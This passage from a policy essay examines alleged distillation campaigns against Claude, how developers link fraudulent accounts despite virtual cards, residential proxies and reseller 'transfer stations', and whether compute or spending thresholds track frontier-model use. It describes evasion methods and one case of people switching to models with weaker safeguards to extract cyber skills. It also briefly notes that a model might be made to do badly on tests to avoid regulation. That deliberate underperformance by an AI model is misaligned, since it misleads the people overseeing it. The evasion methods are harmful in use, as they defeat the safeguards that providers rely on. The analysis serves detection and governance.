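| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Unknown (about 670 in total) |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
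| Moonshot's relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

The two totals for Alibaba can't be added together because the periods they cover overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Anthropic doesn't reconcile them. If the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million fell in the overlap. That leaves 128 million for the other 56 days of the later period, or about 2.3 million a day, which is consistent with a daily peak of nearly 3 million. Growth after early June could explain the whole difference, although Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September.

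The account numbers also measure different things, since 25,000 is the total for the whole 45 days and 3,500 is the number behind the peak. The September report also says that Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, after which Alibaba switched to another pool. The report doesn't explain how these pools relate to the earlier 25,000.

*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, presents the September claims as allegations and includes no reply from the companies. Anthropic says other firms in the industry confirmed some of its February findings, but the detailed evidence still comes only from Anthropic.

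The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a similar accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models.

The advisory is not entirely independent support for Anthropic because it cites the industry's own disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. At least one of the advisory's dates is also wrong or imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

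### Limits on each account

A developer that investigated every account making more than 200 requests in a day would have flagged at least some of Alibaba's accounts, which averaged about 860 at the peak. It could have missed all of Moonshot's, which averaged about 6. Many office workers send a chatbot more than six requests a day, so a limit low enough to catch Moonshot's average account would also flag a large share of ordinary customers.

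Individual accounts can differ widely from the average. A few of Moonshot's accounts may have made hundreds of requests a day while most made almost none. The limit would then have caught the busy accounts, but the developer would still have had to link them to the rest.

A limit on each account also doesn't cap the buyer's total. To send 3 million requests a day without exceeding 200 on any account, Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500. This is possible, since Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The limit would also restrict honest programmers, because their coding tools can send a separate request for each step of a task.

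The joint advisory from NSA, CISA, and FBI recommends watching for signs more specific than a high count, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds use around the clock with no idle periods and sudden changes in the details that identify a user. An account that makes six requests a day may show none of these signs, so the developer has to compare it with other accounts to find it.

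### Evidence that accounts belong together

Payment records can help link accounts to one buyer. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and the advisory also mentions groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. But a buyer can use virtual cards to give each account a different card number, as Anthropic says Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts did. A payment processor might be able to see that all the cards draw on the same funds, even if the developer can't.

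Network evidence depends mainly on IP addresses, the numbers that direct traffic across the internet. Many accounts sharing one address may have the same operator. Alibaba's pool avoided this pattern by using residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections, possibly without the household's knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) describes Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices. The warning is about state-backed hackers rather than AI companies, but it shows how an address can lead investigators to the wrong people.

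Each request also carries metadata, technical details about the device and software that sent it. Anthropic says that metadata let it trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It doesn't say which details identified them. Metadata can identify a buyer as well as link accounts, but some intermediaries remove identifying details before they pass requests on.

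Timing can link accounts whose payments and addresses look unrelated. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to share work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model the day it comes out, so a quick switch is persuasive only alongside other evidence.

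The prompts may be the best evidence of distillation. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Any one of them could have come from an ordinary data analyst. This evidence would be much weaker for the requests that Moonshot relayed, because real people wrote them for their own purposes, so they would vary as much as those of any other large group of users.

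Each type of evidence can miss real links and create false ones.

| Evidence | Why it may miss a link | Innocent customers it may join |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Each account has its own virtual or stolen card | Employees who share a company card |
| Network | Traffic passes through many home connections | Students on a campus network, or users of the same privacy service |
| Device and software | An intermediary removes identifying details | Staff with identical office laptops |
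| Timing | The buyer spreads requests over the day | A class doing the same exercise |
| Prompts | The requests come from real users | Users of an app that adds the same instructions to every request |

Stolen cards and stolen API keys cause another error. If a buyer uses a stolen key, the buyer's requests appear under the account of the company that lost the key. A developer that adds up the account's use will attribute the thief's requests to the victim, and banning the account will cut off both.

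### How small errors join large groups

A test for whether two accounts belong to the same buyer has to be extremely accurate because there are so many pairs to compare. A developer with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 500,000 false links. Also requiring a match on a second test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand would reduce this to about 500, but only if the two tests' errors are independent.

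The signals used to link accounts to one buyer are often not independent. Suppose 300 students on one university course open accounts in the same week. They use identical university laptops on the campus network, and all send the same exercise to the model between ten and eleven in the morning. The accounts match on network, device, timing and prompts, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of a single operator, but all four matches result from the students taking the same course.

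If the students pay for themselves, they are 300 separate buyers. If the university pays, their use should be added together, although nobody was hiding it. Checking payment records and asking the university would be a better way to find out who pays than collecting more data on network traffic.

One false link can also connect many unrelated accounts, because software often treats linked accounts as a group and then joins any groups that share an account. If a consultant logs in to two clients' accounts from one laptop, the software could merge two unrelated companies, along with all their staff. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring two kinds of evidence with different causes before it joins large groups.

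The harm from a mistake depends on what the developer does next. Asking a customer for more information is a modest burden, while a ban can stop a business from working. The advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers altered or less detailed answers without telling them. This makes it harder for a real distiller to adapt, but a customer wrongly linked to a campaign might never learn why its results got worse, and so would have no reason to appeal. SecureWorld warns that behavioural rules can both miss distillation and mistake an honest business's heavy use for it.

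### The buyer behind a reseller

Even if an investigator links accounts perfectly, the links may identify only a reseller. Chinese laboratories often reach American models through "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries that resell access and hide where requests come from. According to SecureWorld, these resellers charge a fraction of the official price. Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and use stolen API keys.

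One such relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts that belonged together were used by more than one buyer.

A total for the whole pool can therefore mislead. If a pool handles a million requests a day for four laboratories, the total is the same whether one sends 700,000 and the others 100,000 each, or each sends 250,000. To work out how much each one used, the developer has to attribute individual requests to laboratories, which requires metadata or prompts that distinguish them.

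The prompts sent from different accounts may not have been stored, in which case investigators can't go back and compare them. Anthropic describes a platform that served researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which doesn't keep prompts. Honest businesses also choose such services, to protect confidential work.

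Some purchases leave no account to link to the final user. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. The original customers had already paid for the tokens, so a developer could correctly count every token it sold and still attribute none of them to SenseTime.

Ownership can be just as hard to establish. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without disclosing its connection to MiniMax. Ownership checks like the ones banks do would help only if the shell company named its real owner or someone else had a record of who owned it.

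A ban can also reset an operator's running total to zero if the developer doesn't connect the operator's new accounts with the banned ones. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

### Identity checks

Identity checks can make it harder to obtain thousands of accounts. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. In February, it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts.

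Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from handing over documents, which partly answers the privacy objection to checking everyone. But an account that makes six requests a day from an ordinary home internet address may never look suspicious enough to be checked.

In April 2025, OpenAI added another kind of check by asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its more advanced models through the API. The applicant had to show a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This kind of check applies however little an account uses, so spreading requests thinly doesn't avoid it, but every honest organisation that wants the model has to pass it too.

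Under a rule of one document per account, a buyer with 5,380 accounts would need 5,380 documents in 90 days. If people lent theirs for $50 each, this would cost about $269,000, which might deter a small reseller but not a large technology company. The check would still be useful, because finding thousands of willing people takes time and leaves more witnesses.

An identity document shows only who opened the account. A student in Singapore with a valid passport may be acting for a laboratory in Beijing. To add up one buyer's purchases, the developer would need to know who pays for the tokens and who receives the answers.

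### Comparing notes with competitors

A buyer that spreads its requests over several developers may look ordinary to each of them. The joint advisory therefore asks developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that offer many companies' models) to correlate what they see. Buyers use all three routes, and some have software that automatically switches to another when one blocks them.

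That switch can itself be evidence. Suppose one developer bans 500 accounts at two o'clock, and by three o'clock another has 500 new accounts, all close to their usage limits. Each event has many possible explanations, but together they suggest that one operator has moved its traffic. Anthropic reports a similar switch by staff at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. They gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

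According to Help Net Security, the agencies think companies should share details including IP addresses, domain names, the names of intermediaries, query volumes and timing. Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts that break their terms.

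Anthropic believes that antitrust law makes it harder for American laboratories to share information, and its June letter asked Congress to make this easier. Sharing a list of addresses used by a known transfer station should cause little difficulty, because the list contains no information about how companies compete. Developers would also need to share query volumes to work out a buyer's total, but these are more sensitive because they could reveal how much business a rival does with a particular customer.

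SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection companies would have. Banks that share information under the US programme described earlier have both an organiser and legal protection.

Privacy also limits what developers can share with each other. Prompts can contain almost anything, and passing them to a competitor could expose people who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, the conversations that Xiaomi relayed to Claude included names, contact details and company data belonging to hundreds of users. Sending those conversations to other developers as evidence would spread the data further. IP addresses are less revealing, but EU law can treat them as personal data too. Developers could limit the harm by sharing only a description of the pattern, such as the fixed part of a repeated prompt.

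### Matching customers without sharing lists

Two developers can look for common customers without exchanging their full lists. In the simplest method, each scrambles its customers' identifiers with the same public function, called a hash, and they compare the results. This does little to protect IP addresses, because the older and still common type has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A rival could hash all of them and see which ones matched.

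Private set intersection, the method that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers, avoids this by adding secret numbers. In one version, the two developers choose secrets a and b and work as follows:

1. The first developer turns each identifier x into a number h(x), raises it to the power a and sends the result.
2. The second developer raises what it receives to the power b and returns it. It also sends its own customers' numbers, raised to the power b.
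3. The first developer raises those numbers to the power a. It now has both lists in the same form, because (h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a.

Identical identifiers produce identical results, so the first developer learns which of its customers are on both lists. The secret power is impractical to find in the kind of arithmetic used, so neither developer can recover the other's remaining customers.

The method needs an exact match, so card numbers don't help if a buyer uses a different card with each developer. A bank account or company tax number would work better, but many API customers never provide one. A dishonest developer could also add identifiers of people who aren't its customers to its list to find out whether they buy from its rival. An outside auditor could check the lists for this.

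Most matches would be innocent, because many companies buy from several developers. A more elaborate protocol could keep a match hidden unless the customer's combined use exceeded a threshold. If the threshold were 10 billion tokens a month, the protocol would reveal a customer who bought 6 billion from one developer and 5 billion from another, but not one who bought 3 billion and 2 billion. This would suit an aggregation rule and reveal less to competitors, but it would still require a reliable customer identifier.

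### Rented chips leave different evidence

The evidence from APIs applies only partly to the customer with 200 training jobs and four cloud accounts. Each of those jobs would cost about $2 million at $5 per chip-hour, which is too much to charge to a handful of stolen cards. The cloud provider would normally have contracts, bank details and staff who had dealt with the customer, so payment and ownership evidence should be much stronger than for a $20 subscription.

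But the provider would have fewer patterns to work with. Someone running thousands of API accounts has many chances to reuse a card, an address or a prompt, while four companies with different directors and banks might never do so. The provider usually can't see the companies' code or data either, so it has no equivalent of the repeated prompts that exposed the distillation campaigns. It may have to rely on connections between the jobs, such as one customer downloading a partly trained model that another had stored.

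Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence that a seller can, at least sometimes, link very large groups of small accounts, but weaker evidence that a cloud provider could link a few large accounts whose owners had planned to keep them apart.

### Estimating what nobody found

The number of detected campaigns doesn't show how many went undetected. Anthropic named three laboratories in February and reported campaigns by seven in September, including some of the same ones. The increase could mean that more companies were distilling Claude, that Anthropic had become better at finding them, or both. The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many belonged to innocent customers.

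A developer could estimate the number of missed campaigns by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 campaigns from payment and network records, the other finds 30 from prompts, and 20 are on both lists. The prompt team found half of the payment team's campaigns. If it also found half of all campaigns, there were 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so they missed 10.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If only 10 campaigns were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 120, with 60 unseen. The true number could be higher still, because a buyer that is careful about payments is probably careful about prompts too, and both teams would then miss the same campaigns.

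Planted accounts would test the developer more directly. With the developer's permission, outside testers would open groups of accounts using a realistic mix of cards, networks and intermediaries, without telling the detection team. They should report how many groups the team found and what share of each group's accounts it linked. A team that links 3,000 of a campaign's 5,000 accounts has discovered the campaign, but if the accounts are equally active, its estimate of the buyer's total usage will be 40 per cent too low.

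To measure false links, reviewers could randomly sample the links the developer's software made between ordinary customers and ask those customers to confirm them. If 15 links in a sample of 300 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5 per cent.

If police seized a transfer station's records or an employee handed them over, the developer could check its tracing against real buyers. It could see how many of the station's accounts it had already banned and whether it had attributed their requests to the right customers. This check would be less informative about the most careful resellers, because they are the least likely to be caught.

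## Whether a total reveals use of frontier models

Suppose sellers linked every account correctly, and a regulator knew exactly how much each buyer spent and how much computing it received. Sceptics of compute thresholds think the regulator could still watch the wrong buyers, because the amount of computing behind a model is a poor guide to what it can do.

### The case against counting compute

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* by Sara Hooker (2024), who then headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. She called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which had 8 billion weights and easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Better data and training methods had raised performance without adding much to the compute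 total. She also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, adds that watching for future dangers could divert staff from present ones.

The size comparisons are weaker than they look because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. BLOOM was also about two years older than Aya 23, so the example shows how fast methods improved, not that a small model can beat the best models of its own year.

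Hooker's point about inference has held up better. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it by using much more compute on each question. As noted earlier, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The customer with 200 jobs could then stop after two, at 10^24 operations, and pay more for every answer instead. That suits a buyer who needs a few thousand very good answers, but not one who serves millions of people.

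There are limits to how far inference can replace training compute. For maths and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 takes 100,000 to a million times more inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also doubts that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times more inference with a model as old as GPT-4. Still, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found no mention of inference in the EU's threshold, the revoked US order or Britain's emerging rules.

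Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a rough measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the thresholds one tool among many and see capability tests as a supplement to them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even if small models sometimes beat larger ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can test models well. If a rule only requires registration, a mistake means some paperwork for a company. The case for using a rough proxy is much weaker when the rule limits what a customer can buy.

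*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position on training compute. Developers can estimate it before a model exists, and outsiders may be able to check it. But the report advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and adopted.

This argument is about which models to regulate. Adding up purchases raises a further difficulty, because many customers use frontier models without training one.

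### What a dollar buys in training compute

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^24 cost about $1.4 million. At 34 per cent of peak speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $165 million.

Rental prices matter more than utilisation. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Renting on demand usually costs more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the chip-rental marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists the company's own rate. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives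 Amazon's price for chips booked and paid for in advance.

| Price per H100-hour | Source of the price | Cost of 10^24 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | What $140 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.2 million | $119 million | 1.2×10^26 |
| $2.00 | Assumption | $1.4 million | $140 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $1.6 million | $165 million | 8.5×10^25 |
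| $3.49 | Jarvislabs, on demand | $2.4 million | $245 million | 5.7×10^25 |
| $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid | $4.2 million | $419 million | 3.3×10^25 |
| $12.29 | Dearest large clouds, on demand | $8.6 million | $862 million | 1.6×10^25 |

A $140 million bill could therefore be for a run above 10^26 or for a smaller one that is still well above the EU's threshold. In practice, a customer that large would negotiate a price near the top of the table, but the regulator would have to know the contract's terms. When the invoice shows chip-hours, they are a better starting point than the dollar total.

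The rise in contract prices also made a fixed dollar threshold stricter between October 2025 and March 2026, because the same money bought 28 per cent fewer chip-hours. Such a threshold is usually expected to loosen over time.

### What a dollar buys through an API

API spending converts to compute very differently. The developer in the European example paid $10 million for a trillion tokens, or $10 per million. If the model has 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and performs two operations per weight, the purchase comes to 2×10^23 operations. That is 1/500 of 10^26 and less than half the compute of one of the 200 training jobs, even though every token came from a strong model. At that price, a buyer would have to spend $5 billion to reach 10^26.

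The same $10 million spent renting H100s at $2 an hour would buy about 7×10^24 operations, 36 times as many as it would through an API. Part of the difference is that API prices cover other costs besides chip time, including developing the model.

The assumed price is realistic. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares models using a mix of three input tokens to one output token, which would make the average price $8 per million. The number of active parameters is a guess, but even with the 600 billion first assumed in the European example, the purchase would come to only about 1 per cent of 10^26.

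Counting operations can even rank a customer using a weak model above one who spends the same amount on a strong model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from 1 cent to $150 per million tokens. At 1 cent, $10 million buys 10^15 input tokens. A model with a billion weights would perform 2×10^24 operations to read them, ten times as many as the strong model did for the same money. A threshold of 10^24 operations would therefore flag the customer using the weak model but not the one using the strong model.

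A compute threshold can therefore miss heavy use of frontier models. Even the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has alleged, with 151 million exchanges, would total only about 6×10^22 operations, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a model with 100 billion active parameters. This matters a great deal for a rule on who may use a frontier model. It matters for a rule on who may train one only where the law counts bought training data toward the buyer's own model, as in the EU.

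### Bills that don't name the model

Dollars would be a better guide if each bill stated which model the customer had used, but many don't.

| How the customer buys | What the bill may show | Who can identify the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Credits spent with a vendor | The cloud provider or the vendor |
| Reseller | The reseller's own product name | The reseller |
| Subscription bundled with other services | A price per employee | The company that sells the bundle |
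| Software with a model inside | The price of the software | The software company |
| Automatic routing between models | One rate for all requests | Whoever runs the router |

Routing is the hardest case for a finance department because the mix of models can change while the bill stays the same. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month for 50 billion tokens from a service that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model. If the service sends 5 per cent of the tokens to the frontier model in January and 15 per cent in February, the firm's frontier use triples from 2.5 billion to 7.5 billion tokens, but its bill is still $100,000.

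A bill that names the model but gives only a dollar amount is consistent with a wide range of token counts. At Opus 5.5's list prices, $10 million buys 2.5 trillion input tokens or 500 billion output tokens. Discounts widen the range further. Zhu found three prices for one model at the same time, from its developer's launch offer, a price-comparison service and resellers.

The model name on a bill can also be false. Ansari lists companies that lie about which model they run among the threats to a monitoring system. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly sent customers' requests to Claude. If so, those customers' bills would have named the wrong company's model. A reliable record of model use therefore has to come from both the company that runs the model and the last seller in the chain.

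### How fast prices are falling

Researchers agree that a given level of AI capability is getting cheaper, but not on how fast. A September 2026 report from Epoch AI found that prices were falling 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes the method, which tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could reach a certain score on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

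*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu estimates a much slower fall of about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent, and found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. calculated the cost of completing a test, including all the tokens the model used. They focused on the cheapest ways to reach a given score, so their figures suit a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest option. Zhu compared list prices per token across the whole market and adjusted them for capability. The studies also cover different periods.

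Those differences may not explain everything. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, prices per token fell by 37 and 57 per cent a year, far short of Epoch AI's rate. Zhu couldn't test Epoch AI's result directly because the data on the price of a completed task covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. In Epoch AI's earlier work, annual price falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

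The disagreement has large consequences for a fixed dollar threshold, such as a rule that applies to anyone who spends $10 million a year on model access. The table shows what $10 million worth of work would cost after two years if each rate continued, though the rates may not continue.

| Estimate | Cost of the same work after two years |
|---|---|
| Zhu, 40 per cent a year | $3.6 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 5-fold to 10-fold a year | $100,000 to $400,000 |
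| Epoch AI, 13-fold a year | About $60,000 |

On any of these estimates, a buyer could eventually do work that would once have triggered a report while staying well below the threshold, so it would not need to split its purchases. The threshold would go out of date fastest for the newest capabilities. Epoch AI found that the cost of a level of performance fell by an average of 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached that level, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

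A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter over time for a buyer who always uses the latest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Training costs have also risen. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The threshold would therefore catch more frontier users and developers each year, but it would also miss more people with capabilities that were at the frontier when lawmakers wrote the rule.

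### Updating the threshold

Lawmakers can change a threshold as the technology changes, but they have reasons both to raise it and to lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a few dozen staff might want to raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold works only if models below it remain safe. Improvements in training methods are therefore a reason to lower it.

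Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. If 400 models were released and the threshold covered the top 5 per cent, the regulator would have 20 to examine. But it would still cover only 20 if half of the 400 were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler are more hopeful about "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 1.1×10^25 operations two years from now would count the same as a run of 10^26 today. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of capability, though more developers would reach it every year.

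A dollar threshold could follow a price index in the same way, if regulators could agree on an index. Zhu estimates that prices fall by 29 to 59 per cent a year, depending on the statistical method and on whether the index includes six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. At those rates, a $10 million threshold would fall to between $7.1 million and $4.1 million after one year. At Epoch AI's rate, it would fall to about $770,000.

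Leaving out the six suspect tests hardly changed Zhu's ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them enough to cut the rate of decline by more than half under some methods. A rule that depends only on which models are strongest is therefore better supported than one that adjusts a dollar amount for how much stronger they are.

### Counting tokens by model

A regulator could use such a ranking to sort models into classes, and sellers would then count each customer's tokens separately for each class. If the threshold were 50 billion tokens a month from the top class, the customer who bought a trillion tokens from a strong model over ten months would average twice the limit, while none of the 10^15 tokens that the other customer bought from a tiny model would count toward it.

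The seller would need to record the customer, the model and version, the month, and the number of tokens read and written, but not the prompts. Leaving out prompts reduces the privacy problem, which Ansari considers more serious for monitoring individual queries than for monitoring training runs. Resellers and software companies would have to pass the same details up or down the supply chain, or the count couldn't trace use beyond them.

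Much of the necessary technology exists. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the running of models and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis. But that finding assumes that the company running the models cooperates and that users have low to medium skill. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Sellers also can't count tokens for a customer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

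Tokens are also an uneven unit. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a question that another model answers in fifty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure of capability that combines training compute, T, with inference compute, I. With logarithms to base 10 and the weight on training set to 1, it would be:

score = log T + w × log I

It is hard to choose w. The general exchange rate between inference and training given above implies a w between about 0.7 and 1, but the figures for maths and coding suggest a lower value, perhaps 0.6 or 0.7. A single score would therefore be too high for some models and too low for others, depending on the task. The score would also vary with how each customer used the model, so the developer couldn't calculate it once and publish it.

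A related problem is that a limit on chip capacity set in TPP, which counts only speed, would allow more use of models as newer hardware replaced old. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of how well chips run models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

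### Duties based on tested capability

Testing models directly avoids the need for a proxy. For example, if a model could break into well-defended computer systems without help, the law could require its seller to identify heavy users, regardless of what the model cost to train or run.

But a developer can't test a model until it exists. Developers may also train models for the tests, which would make ordinary models look stronger than they are, or they may have a reason to make a model do badly if a high score brings new duties. Someone also has to run the tests, which is why *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends using compute as the measure for now.

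*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that a threshold based on both compute and testing might be better than one based on either alone. Training compute is best suited to finding candidates for testing, so it could determine which models to test, and the results could determine which models bring duties for their sellers. Token counts for those models would then identify the heavy users, without relying on a buyer's total spending as a measure of what the buyer can do.

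### Which total predicts the conduct?

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes the choice of measure as a trade-off, because training compute is easy to measure but may predict risk poorly, while figures on actual use may predict risk well but be hard to obtain. Nobody has published a comparison showing how large this trade-off is for API customers.

Developers could make the comparison with records they already hold. For a rule against distillation, they would need a list of confirmed cases and a large random sample of other customers. They would calculate four monthly totals for each customer: dollars, operations, all tokens, and tokens from top-class models. They would then set a threshold for each total so that all four flagged the same number of customers, and see which flagged the most confirmed cases.

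Suppose a developer has a million customers, 200 of them confirmed distillers, and sets one threshold on total dollars and another on total top-class tokens so that each flags 1,000 customers. If the dollar threshold flags 50 of the distillers and the token threshold flags 120, the token threshold is clearly better, though 880 of the customers it flags are not confirmed distillers. With 200 cases, its 60 per cent detection rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The developer should choose the thresholds using one period's records and test them on a later period's, because prices and models change.

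The list of confirmed cases would be biased, since developers probably found many of them by looking for heavy use. Any measure of volume would therefore seem better at detecting cases than it is. Random audits of customers with low totals would help correct this, although auditors might have to examine thousands of customers to find a few cases. Totals could also reveal less about other conduct. Someone who uses a frontier model to plan a single cyber attack may need so few tokens that no total would distinguish them from an ordinary programmer.

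A rule on training needs a different comparison. Independent testers would measure the dangerous capabilities of a few hundred models, including some trained well below the thresholds, and researchers would check how well training compute, effective compute and the combined score predicted the results. Models just below 10^25 and 10^26 would be the most informative. If many of them scored as high as models above the thresholds, the sceptics would be right about the thresholds. If almost none did, the thresholds would be a good way to choose models for testing.
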